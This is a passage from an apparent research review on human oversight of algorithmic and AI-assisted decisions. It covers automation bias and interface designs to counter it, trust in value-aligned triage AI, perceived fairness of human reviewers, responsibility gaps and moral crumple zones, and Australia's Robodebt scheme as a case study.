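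Physicians got the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial doesn't show which of them helped. It also doesn't show whether physicians judged more for themselves or deferred to a second machine. If they deferred, the design will fail whenever the other three models share ChatGPT's mistake. The design takes physicians little effort, but someone has to run three extra models for every recommendation.

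A general warning about AI error takes less effort to add. In three experiments, Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to decide whether tissue samples showed an invented disease, judging by whether dark or light cells were more common. A biased AI gave advice on 60 samples, and participants then classified 25 more on their own. In the first experiment, students who learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its wrong suggestions than students who learned that it was right 80% of the time. They also carried less of its bias into the samples they classified alone. The two descriptions are equivalent, so designers can influence how critically people read a score by choosing which one to display. By the same logic, Schlicker's physicians might have been more alert if they had read "4% wrong".

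A more general warning about errors and bias also reduced the bias people picked up from the AI. But in the third experiment, people who had both the AI and a warning still made more errors than people who had no AI.

### Telling reviewers about errors or about their responsibility

Organisations often warn reviewers that the software can be wrong, or remind them that the decision is theirs. *Check the box!*, a 2023 experiment, compared the two messages in hiring. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, played HR staff. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants with the help of a dashboard. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these mistakes only by clicking through from the overview to an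 applicant's details.

One group got basic instructions. A second also read that similar systems had made errors and that checking was essential. A third read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and required them to verify the dashboard's assessment. They also read that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

The warning about errors led people to check somewhat more. For the first job, the group with the warning opened 15 pages of detailed information on average, compared with 8 in the basic group. For the second, they spent 32 seconds reading applicants' chatbot interviews, compared with 15. Yet they didn't choose significantly better applicants. They picked 4.39 of the five best applicants for the first job, against 4.10 in the basic group, and 4.39 against 4.46 for the second. They felt better about their choices, though, rating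 them 4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72. A warning that raises confidence more than accuracy could give an organisation a false sense of security.

The message about responsibility made no significant difference to checking or choices, possibly because participants in every group already felt that the researchers were evaluating them. *Check the box!* also cites earlier research in which people performed better when they were held accountable for how they decided, but not for the outcome. Asking people on a form what they checked may therefore do more than telling them they are responsible.

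Every group got more than four of five choices right, so the task was easy and left little room for improvement. People who checked more chose better applicants. This is only a correlation, and careful people may both check more and choose better, but it suggests that checking is worth encouraging in harder tasks.

The experiment also compared dashboards that gave each applicant a single overall score with dashboards that rated education, abilities and personality separately. Participants chose equally well with either.

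### Several options and added friction

An interface that shows several reasonable options makes the person compare them, whereas a single recommendation can simply be accepted or rejected. 412 Food Rescue's list of recipients is an example of offering several options.

Medical Economics (2025) reports a trial in which physicians chose between continuing a patient's current treatment and changing it. Some saw one alternative, and others saw two to four with similar risks and benefits. Those with more alternatives were more likely to change the treatment. In a case about refilling an opioid prescription, they were nearly twice as likely to switch the patient to another kind of painkiller. A well-known 1995 study had suggested the opposite, that extra choices make physicians more likely to keep the default. The newer trial tested menus of treatments rather than AI advice. A longer menu also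 takes longer to read, and it helps only if it includes the right option.

Designers can also slow people down, for example by making them wait or write down why the machine might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which asking people why a suggestion might be wrong reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, so an organisation that uses staff ratings to decide which features to keep may remove the most useful one.

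Friction doesn't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. They failed especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the ones who most need prompting. Physicians who get too many prompts may also stop reading them, a problem known as alert fatigue.

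An interface can push people towards agreeing with the machine by making it slower to disagree. Suppose a council officer can accept a fraud score with one click but has to write a paragraph to override it. The paragraph may improve the record, but the extra work also encourages the officer to accept the score. Asking for a sentence either way would remove that incentive.

### Planted errors and workload limits

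An organisation can counter complacency by deliberately adding wrong outputs and telling reviewers when they miss one. *Check the box!* recommends this, arguing that experiencing a failure changes behaviour more than reading about one, but did not test it. Biermann's result on showing correct answers gives the idea some indirect support.

Planting errors can add little to a reviewer's workload. In an invented example, an officer spends ten minutes on each of 40 claims a day, and the software gets 1% of claims wrong, so the officer sees a real error about every two and a half days. Planting one error a day would add ten minutes of work and raise the share of wrong outputs the officer sees from 1% to about 3.4%.

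Planted cases also let an agency measure what share of errors its reviewers catch, which it needs to know to judge whether review helps. A precise estimate takes many cases. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 26% to 54%. If they catch 80 of 200, the range narrows to 33% to 47%.

Planting wrong decisions carries risks. The agency has to make sure none of them reaches a real claimant. Staff may learn to recognise the fakes and check the real decisions less carefully. Vicente and Matute also note that people who see a machine fail early may become too reluctant to use it, so frequent planted errors could replace automation bias with algorithm aversion.

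None of these designs works if people have no time to use it. Suppose the council adds a two-minute step in which officers write down their own view. In the 400 minutes that used to cover 40 claims, an officer can now handle 33. If the council keeps the target at 40, officers will have two minutes less to read each file and will commit to a first view based on less information. The software could limit each officer to 33 claims a day, but the backlog would then need extra staff.

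### Showing what the model leaves out

Confidence ratings, error warnings and planted mistakes mainly help people notice wrong predictions, and do little when a prediction is sound but acting on it would be unfair. For example, an officer who sees a green light beside a fraud score would not learn from it that the claimant has just fled a violent partner.

Asking for the officer's view first could help with such cases, if the question is what should happen to the claimant rather than how likely fraud is. Offering several options could also help, because "pay now and check later" may be the right answer even when the score is accurate. These are reasonable guesses, but the experiments with heart sounds, dots and tissue samples can't confirm them, because those tasks gave people nothing to weigh except accuracy.

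An interface can support ethical judgment more directly by showing the consequences of each choice. According to Agudo and colleagues, only 18% of the prisoners whom RisCanvi classifies as high-risk go on to reoffend, but officials don't see this figure when they use the system. When an official decides whether to release such a prisoner early, refusing does less expected harm only if a new offence is more than about 4.6 times as bad as needlessly keeping someone in prison (0.82 / 0.18). People can disagree about that ratio, but the words "high risk" alone don't prompt an official to consider it. A benefits screen could similarly show how long a refused family would wait for an appeal and how much money would be lost by paying a false claim.

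The other useful addition is a list of facts that the model doesn't use. The dashboard in *Check the box!* didn't account for the meaning of "Magister", and participants had to open another page to find this out. A council could state on the first screen that the score leaves out illness, a recent separation and anything the claimant has written in the notes field, and show those notes alongside. Officers would then know where their own judgment is most likely to add something.

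Showing people more facts can also introduce more prejudice. In an experiment described by Agudo and colleagues, Green and Chen varied defendants' race. Participants were more inclined to follow the algorithm when it rated a Black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk. Someone therefore has to decide which of the omitted facts should count, and leave the rest off the screen.

Some ethical problems are patterns across thousands of cases, which a caseworker can't see on screen. The people who build and configure a model can see these patterns only if their software displays them. Narayanan (2025), in *Designing for Ethical AI*, used hiring data to test eight tools that help people with little expertise build models. Very few showed how results differed between groups of applicants, and most gave users no meaningful way to adjust the fairness settings. A manager using such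 a tool can choose a goal without seeing whom it will harm, much like the participants who cheated by turning a dial towards profit.

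## What makes people trust decisions shared with a machine?

People tend to trust a machine more when it reflects their priorities, and those subject to a decision tend to find it fairer when a human helps make it. Both kinds of trust can rise while the decisions get worse, so neither shows that the decisions are good.

### Trust and trustworthiness

A council officer who relies on a fraud score and a claimant who accepts the result trust the system for different reasons. The officer can compare the score with hundreds of files, while the claimant sees one result, may not know that the software exists, and can judge only by things like whether anyone listened. Whether the system deserves either person's trust depends instead on how well the software predicts and whether the council treats people rightly.

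Calibrated trust differs from a high level of trust. Suppose the software is right about 80 of 100 claims, and two officers each accept 80 of its outputs. The first accepts only the correct ones. The second accepts correct and incorrect outputs at the same rate, so lets 16 errors through and rejects 16 correct outputs. Both officers could truthfully report the same amount of trust in the software.

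Checking calibration this way requires a right answer to compare with, and ethical decisions often lack one. If two casualties have comparable injuries, experienced medics may disagree about whom to treat first. A US military research programme has therefore tested a different basis for trust, which is whether the machine decides as the person would.

### Medics and machines with the same priorities

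The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) runs In the Moment, a programme that steers algorithms towards the priorities of particular people. It began with battlefield triage. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm.

DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) proposed adapting a test from medical imaging to triage decisions. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ ends on a scan, so researchers check whether an algorithm's boundary falls within the range that radiologists draw. Triage professionals would also see decisions made by an algorithm that accounted for key human attributes, a baseline algorithm that didn't, and a human professional. They would say which decision-maker they would delegate to, without knowing which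 was which.

The main figures come from *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues), which tested 64 US military medical staff, most of them combat medics. It measured four priorities: how much the staff favoured patients who weren't to blame for the situation, how much they favoured their own unit, how far they protected themselves, and whether they would search for more casualties or stay with the ones they had. They then rated their trust in several AI decision-makers that shared their priorities to different degrees.

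Similarity raised trust only slightly. Its correlation with trust was 0.22 when the AI matched a single priority and 0.23 when it matched several, so it accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. Yet when medics had to delegate to either the matched AI or the baseline, they chose the matched one 85% of the time. Both results can hold because a small difference can settle a forced choice, as it would for a medic who rated one AI 3.6 out of 5 and the other 3.4.

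That 85% matches the programme's target for its second phase, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of the contractors. But the medics were choosing between two AI systems, so the figure doesn't show how many would have refused both or preferred a human colleague.

The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran related trials with military medics in Colchester and at Brize Norton in October 2025. Researchers measured the medics' priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality, including whether they would treat an injured attacker or the victim first. The medics then reviewed the decisions of a lead "medic" whose priorities were either similar to theirs or different, and decided whether they would delegate to that person. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. Dstl's account of the trials, *Military medics trial AI for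 the battlefield*, published in March 2026, gives no results.

Not telling medics that a decision-maker is an AI is a good way to isolate the effect of similar priorities, because a dislike of machines can't affect their choices. But this method can't show whether they would delegate to a decision-maker they knew was a machine, which is what an army would ask them to do.

Some differences between a person and a decision-maker affect trust much more than others. In their 2026 paper, Keswani and colleagues describe research by Borders and colleagues in which medics were willing to delegate to someone who took more or fewer personal risks than they did, within a professionally acceptable range. But medics who ignored group membership in their own triage often refused to delegate to a colleague who put their own group first. A single similarity score could hide this, since it may be the same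 for a small difference over risk as for a moral objection.

People with no medical training also trust a machine more when it agrees with them. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, had 263 civilians make triage choices and then showed them an artificial decision-maker that chose the same way or the opposite way in a similar case. Participants had 1.87 times the odds of giving a higher trust rating when it chose the same way.

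The same pilot showed some participants an explanation by default, let others click to see one, and gave the rest none. Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the AI, but the estimated effect was larger among people who disagreed. Compared with being able to click for an explanation, having none reduced the odds of higher trust by about 36% among those who disagreed and about 10% among those who agreed. The differences between the groups weren't statistically significant, so the pilot can't establish either pattern.

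### Sharing someone's reasons

A machine can make the same choice as a person for reasons that the person would reject. In a survey published at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, Keswani and colleagues asked 150 Americans whether this matters to them. Participants considered three imaginary AIs that were equally accurate. The first couldn't explain its answer. The second could, but its reasoning might feel foreign to a human. The third reasoned as "a thoughtful, informed person" would.

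About 87% of respondents could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the third AI. A clear majority preferred it for five of 16 specific uses, including advising on moral dilemmas, allocating medical care, deciding bail and military targeting. People were least likely to have a preference about tasks such as predicting the weather or scheduling a meeting. For self-driving cars and kidney allocation, more than a quarter thought it essential that an AI decide as they would if they had enough time and information, though most thought accuracy was essential.

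The wording probably led more people to favour the third AI, since few would object to a thoughtful, informed reasoner. The systems were also equally accurate, so participants did not have to choose between a familiar way of reasoning and a better success rate, as a hospital may. The participants never used any of the systems. The survey found no clear majority for human-like reasoning in the other 11 uses, so it supports a preference for it in some serious decisions rather than a general demand.

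Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated reasons from decisions in an experiment with 121 people in the US and UK. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, then compared three AI advisors on eight everyday dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For a person who put loved ones first, the advisors might answer as follows:

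- Keep the family time, because being present is how you care for your children.
- Keep the family time, because saying no now leaves you free for a bigger offer later.
- Take the promotion, because the money will help you care for your children.

When participants chose which advisor to ask, they most often picked the kind that gave the third answer, which appealed to their values but recommended the opposite decision. They chose it 40% of the time. People may want an advisor to raise a consideration they care about but have overlooked. The researchers also inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking for it, so some participants may not have seen the recommendation as opposed to their own.

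This preference weakened when participants considered using the advisors for new tasks. The share who rejected all three advisors also rose with the machine's role, from 12% when participants would only consult it to 38% when it would act on their behalf. These were hypothetical everyday tasks, but the results show that someone can prefer a machine with their own values to one without them and still not want either to act for them, which a forced choice would not reveal.

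### Does a human make a decision seem fairer?

In most of these studies, people thought decisions were fairer or more legitimate when a human helped make them. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026) reports an experiment in which 264 people assessed a legal decision after learning who had made it. They rated an AI judge as less fair than a human judge, both in how it reached the decision and in how it treated the people involved. They rated a human and an AI together much like a human alone.

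*Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports a similar preference in a larger experiment on child protection services in Finland, which compared a representative sample of 3,245 citizens with 842 senior public administrators. Both groups considered algorithmic decisions more legitimate when officials kept some discretion and when the algorithm was transparent. The effects were larger among the administrators, so officials who rely on their own reactions may overestimate how much a human reviewer will reassure the public.

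Patients often want a human too. *Patients' Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* describes work by Longoni and Bonezzi in which 40% of people signed up for a diagnosis from a human provider, compared with 26% for one from an AI. Most preferred the human even at a higher risk of misdiagnosis. In *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a more recent focus-group study, patients saw some value in AI as a second check on routine matters, but one said, "I think the doctor should have that final say."

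One explanation is that people think moral decisions require a mind. According to Smith and colleagues, a 2018 study by Bigman and Gray found that people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military, partly because they thought machines lacked agency and feelings. But a 2022 study by Candrian and Scherer found that people were more willing to delegate to an AI than to a human, because the AI had no motives of its own and so seemed less likely to betray them. A person's preference may depend on whether they worry more about a lack of feeling or about self-interest. For example, a claimant who expects an officer to be prejudiced could reasonably prefer the software.

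Another explanation is that people want someone who can make an exception. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports on workshops where 60 people in Finland, Germany, the UK and the US discussed algorithms for stroke diagnosis, hiring, credit and law enforcement. Participants saw AI as good at mechanical tasks but too rigid for morally complex ones. They thought it lacked what the paper calls "negotiability", the ability to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around the system. This is close to one half of ethical judgment, noticing when a rule fits a case badly. The workshops took place in 2019, before most people had talked to a capable language model, so people today might find AI less rigid.

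Algorithm aversion can be reasonable in moral decisions. A claimant in an unusual situation, for example, may have good reason to want a person to hear about it. But someone who rejects a more accurate diagnosis only because a machine made it accepts a greater risk to their health.

Which human is involved also matters. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found that, of the factors they tested, only the decision-maker's profile changed people's views of the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity. The profile affected perceived fairness through ability and integrity, but not through benevolence. So a well-meaning reviewer who doesn't understand the case may do little to reassure people.

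People often see automated decisions as less fair than human ones, but closing part of that gap may not require a human. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), which drew on 4,250 participants and three kinds of public decision, found that giving reasons made decisions seem fairer. An agency can give every claimant reasons, provided they are the real reasons for the decision.

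### When trust is not deserved

People can trust a machine more than it deserves because it shares their priorities. Suppose one AI shares all of a medic's priorities but misreads the injuries in 20% of cases, while a second departs from those priorities in 10% of cases and misreads the injuries in 5%. If either fault leads to a decision the medic would reject, and the faults are independent, the medic would reject 20% of the first AI's decisions and 14.5% of the second's. The medic should choose the second, unless it departs from the medic's priorities in ways the medic finds intolerable, such as neglecting patients from other units.

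*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that a rational person decides whether to delegate by weighing an agent's values, its accuracy and its reach (what it can act on). Delegating every kind of decision would require the agent's values to be nearly identical to the person's own. But for a limited set of decisions, it can be better to delegate to a capable agent even if its values differ somewhat.

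Using similarity as the test also raises an ethical problem. A medic who puts their own unit first may trust an AI that does the same, while a wounded soldier from another unit has good reason not to. The In the Moment trials measure the trust of the people who would delegate, not of the casualties. Comparing the AI with a range of respected medics, as DARPA planned, guards against one person's eccentric priorities but not against a prejudice that most of them share.

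DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024) recognises that trust can be misplaced, and describes the aim as AI that people are willing to trust "and not be foolish to do so". *Challenges and Choices when Evaluating Alignment in Human-AI Systems* (McVay and de Visser, 2025) argues that researchers must test whether aligned systems are actually better, as well as whether users trust them more. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that a system should estimate when its user trusts it too much in grave decisions and try to correct this. Under this proposal, a machine that shares a medic's priorities would sometimes have to give the medic reasons to doubt it.

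Adding a human can mislead people in the same way. Telling participants that a human and an AI had made the court's decision together was enough for them to rate its fairness close to a human judge's. A court whose judge approved everything could presumably have carried the same label. According to its title, an earlier experiment cited in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) found that putting a human in the loop increased uptake of automated decisions and decreased their accuracy. This fits the wider finding that people who review a machine that outperforms them tend to make its results worse.

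Public acceptance matters in its own right. *Fair governance with humans and machines* cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler in which people who thought a procedure was fair were more likely to see the government as legitimate and to obey the law. A democracy should also give some weight to how its citizens want to be governed. If most of them want a person to decide whether to take children into care, a small gain in accuracy from using a machine may not justify overruling them. Someone who loses a benefit may value a respectful hearing even if it doesn't change the result.

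People say they want respect and flexibility from a human reviewer, which is a good reason to give them a real hearing but a poor reason to merely make them think they have had one. A reviewer can provide both by reading the claimant's account, explaining the decision and having the power to change it. If the reviewer only clicks "approve", the claimant gets neither, and their trust depends on not knowing how the office works. An agency that cites public acceptance as its reason for keeping a human reviewer should therefore be willing to tell claimants how long reviewers spend on a case and how often they change the outcome, then ask whether the process still seems fair.

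## Who is responsible when a shared decision does harm?

Someone can usually be held fairly responsible for the harm, because people chose the machine, set its goals and decided how much time a reviewer would have. But whoever was closest to the machine when it failed often gets most of the blame, while the people who made the earlier choices get little.

### The responsibility gap

On a common view, people are responsible for a result only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that learning machines can leave nobody who meets this standard. Operators of an ordinary machine know from its manual what it will do if they use it as described, so they are responsible for the result. The manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else. But no manual can describe the exact behaviour of a machine that keeps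 learning while in use, and neither the operator nor the programmer can predict what it will do.

Matthias gives the example of software that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images and is meant for rural areas without an experienced pathologist. Its designers took great care that it wouldn't miss cancers, which makes it more likely to flag healthy people. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer for a particular false alarm, because the programmer chose the less dangerous kind of error and no expert was available to check the result.

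This argument moves too quickly from being unable to predict a particular error to not being responsible for it. A clinic that uses the software knows that some healthy patients will get a false diagnosis, even if it can't know which ones. It can decide whether to seek a second opinion before anyone has surgery. Matthias anticipates this point and answers that a statistical fact is no guarantee against error. But people are responsible for the risks they choose to take, as well as for harms they foresee in detail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin and can't blame the coin for the outcome, even though they couldn't predict it.

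Some harms will still be nobody's fault. As Matthias notes, society already shares the cost of these harms through taxes and insurance, so victims can get compensation.

### Two conditions for human control

"Meaningful human control" is a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted to define it precisely enough for engineers to design for it. Having a person present isn't sufficient, and neither is having a person whose button press the system needs. They propose two necessary conditions:

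- **Tracking.** The system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The system here includes people and procedures as well as software.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who helps to design or use the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, or is in a position to understand this. The same person must also be in a position to see that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

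Tracking depends on what would happen if the facts were different. In one well-known case, software learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow in the background. Its answers were good until someone showed it a husky in the snow, which it identified as a wolf.

Both conditions can be applied to the council's fraud score. The claimant with two new bank accounts gets the same score whether she is committing fraud, which is a reason to refuse her claim, or has just left a violent partner, which is a reason to pay it. The software alone therefore doesn't track these reasons, but it probably does when combined with an officer who can phone her and has the power to pay. If the officer refuses every high-scoring claim, the combination doesn't track them either.

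To see how tracing can fail, suppose the provider's engineers know that the score is unreliable for people who have recently moved, but assume that the council is responsible for any wrongful refusal. The council's benefits manager accepts that responsibility but has never seen the test results and thinks the score is nearly always right. Nobody both understands the software and feels answerable for its use, so there is a responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between weapon programmers and military commanders.

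The council could close this gap by getting the test results and training the manager to use them. If she had received the results but never read them, there would be no gap, because she would have been in a position to understand. The provider may also be at fault for withholding the results, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that designers must enable users to check a system. On this account, a responsibility gap is usually one that organisations create and can fix.

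The conditions don't specify whose reasons matter or how reliably a system must respond to them. A council that wants to save money and a claimant who wants a fair hearing could disagree about whether the same software is under control. People can also do wrong with a system that is under control. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war, both conditions hold, and the commander is to blame for the unlawful attack.

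### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) has the opposite worry to Matthias and fears that people will too easily find someone to blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly manually. One of them pulled the nose up, which stalled the aircraft. The nose eventually rose so far that the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half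 minutes after the sensors froze.

French investigators cited the design of the aircraft's feedback, the crew's training and the pilots' responses. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, and some mentioned only later in the story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors on other aircraft. Elish also points to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Under that standard, when a handover goes badly, only the pilot can be judged to have failed.

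In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

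These operators did make mistakes. The Uber driver, for example, was looking down before the crash. But Elish argues that their employers and the designers had put them in a job that people do badly, watching a machine for hours and then taking over in seconds. The cases don't show how often operators get too much of the blame, because Elish chose them to illustrate the idea. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses and newspapers blamed the computer. Its operators had no way to see the fault, and by the time the accidents became public, months of investigation had already pointed to the manufacturer. Operators may be most at risk of unfair blame when an accident is sudden and public and they were visibly at the controls.

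### People who only approve

An organisation can also deliberately put someone in a position to take the blame. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses "quasi-automation" for systems that are effectively automated because the person involved only rubber-stamps the results.

In one of Wagner's cases, police search air passengers whom an algorithm has picked out from booking records and social media. Officers can in theory ignore a suggestion, but Wagner thinks they rarely do, partly because the police use each search to test the algorithm. The officer is personally liable for a mistaken search, but the software's developers are not. The evidence for this case is thin because it comes partly from conversations with people who know the field. The figures on timing are better documented. EU border guards have 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Drivers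 of partly self-driving cars need about 10 seconds to take back basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control.

Such reviewers can also help an organisation avoid the rules for fully automated decisions, although European data protection authorities have said that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement.

Wagner proposes seven signs for telling real review from quasi-automation. Reviewers should have enough time, suitable qualifications, support with distressing work and all the relevant information. They should not have to adapt to the machine or carry heavy liability for its failures. They should have the authority to change its decisions and regularly do so.

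The last sign can mislead. If a machine is wrong in 1% of cases, a perfect reviewer will overrule it only 1% of the time, and will look much like someone who approves almost everything without reading it. To tell them apart, an agency would need to know which decisions the reviewer changed, or test the reviewer with planted errors. Wagner's signs are more useful for spotting where real review is impossible, such as when a person has 12 seconds and can't see the file.

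### How people divide the blame

Experiments give some support to Elish's worry. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car under shared control killed a pedestrian. When only the human or only the machine had made an error, people blamed that one more. When both had made errors, they blamed the machine less. Many real failures involve errors by both, because a human supervisor who misses a machine's error has also made one.

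Mock-juror studies test whether a doctor is legally safer following an AI's advice or rejecting it. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had 2,000 American adults each read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation of either standard or non-standard care. The patient was harmed in every version. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. When it had recommended non-standard care, participants showed no similar leniency towards doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

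In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, mock jurors judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had spotted the problem than if the AI had missed it too. A radiologist who expects this has a reason to act on every warning, even those that are probably false.

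An invented example shows how this could distort a doctor's choice. Suppose a patient who comes to harm wins in court 70% of the time if the doctor wrongly overrode the AI, but 50% of the time if the doctor followed bad advice. Let *q* be the probability that the AI is right. Overriding it leads to a successful claim with probability 0.7 × *q*, and following it with probability 0.5 × (1 − *q*). Overriding therefore carries less legal risk only when *q* is below about 42%. If both mistakes are equally bad for the patient, the doctor should override whenever *q* is below 50%. Between 42% and 50%, the doctor lowers their legal risk by following advice that is probably wrong.

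This incentive especially discourages ethical judgment. A doctor who spares a frail patient a painful treatment may have to depart from both the AI's recommendation and standard care, and could then cite neither in their defence if the patient dies sooner. A record of what the patient wanted would help. The experiments may overstate the danger, because real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case together, and doctors may not know how jurors would react.

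Aviation has a partial remedy in the "just culture" that EU rules call for. Wagner describes this as a culture where organisations don't punish front-line staff for actions in keeping with their training and experience, but don't tolerate gross negligence. A hospital that adopted this principle could protect a doctor who overrode the AI for a good reason but turned out to be wrong, at least from discipline by the hospital.

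### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services set up the Robodebt scheme in 2015 to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their earnings. The system did not use machine learning. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), it divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported. If they couldn't, it demanded repayment.

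Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other half she earns nothing, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. Her yearly income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so the system counts A$500 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight (an invented rule), it calculates an overpayment of A$175 a fortnight and bills her for A$2,275, although she owes nothing. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission on the scheme explained in The Conversation that averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

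Officials had used averaging before, but with human checks. According to the Royal Commission, they did so "relatively seldom, usually by agreement with the recipient", and alongside other information that suggested the answer was reliable (reported in LSJ, an Australian legal magazine). Robodebt removed these checks. The department could then start as many cases in a week as it used to start in a year, reports ACS, Australia's professional association for computing. At the peak in 2017, it sent 20,000 debt notices a week. The debts could go back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people might need payslips from jobs they had left years earlier. The Royal Commission concluded that "removing the human element" was "a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*).

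Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, a trade publication. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, which it later had to pay back. Some people went hungry, and some took their own lives. The government had expected to save about A$1.5 billion, but the Australian Greens' *Robodebt* cites a Royal Commission estimate that the scheme had a net cost of A$565 million.

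That estimate came before the latest compensation. A first class-action settlement paid victims about A$112 million in 2022, but did not reflect what the Royal Commission later uncovered. In June 2026, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people will share it, an average of A$3,800 each. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

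Matthias's argument doesn't apply here, because anyone could have predicted what the calculation would do to people with irregular earnings. Officials also knew about the legal problem, because the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had advised that using averages in this way was unlawful. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor this advice, and the committee approved it. After public criticism, the department paused the scheme in January 2017. It resumed after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was consistent with the law. It continued until the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging did not comply with the law.

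In July 2023, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that it made many people feel like criminals, as Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Claimants had in effect become the crumple zone, because the department treated the machine's calculation errors as their dishonesty until they could prove otherwise.

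In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026. It found that two former officials, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet submission, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. They included Scott Morrison, who had authorised work on the proposal as minister and later became prime minister. The National Anti-Corruption Commission didn't refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they made during its investigation can't be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

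Eleven years after Cabinet approval, taxpayers have paid the compensation and nobody faces prosecution as a result of the investigation. The investigation covered only certain events and considered only whether the six had been corrupt. Officials can fail badly at their jobs without being corrupt, and the usual remedy is workplace discipline. Because officials may have left by the time an inquiry reports, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended changing the law so that the public service can make disciplinary findings against former staff and former agency heads.

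### Tying legal fault to real control

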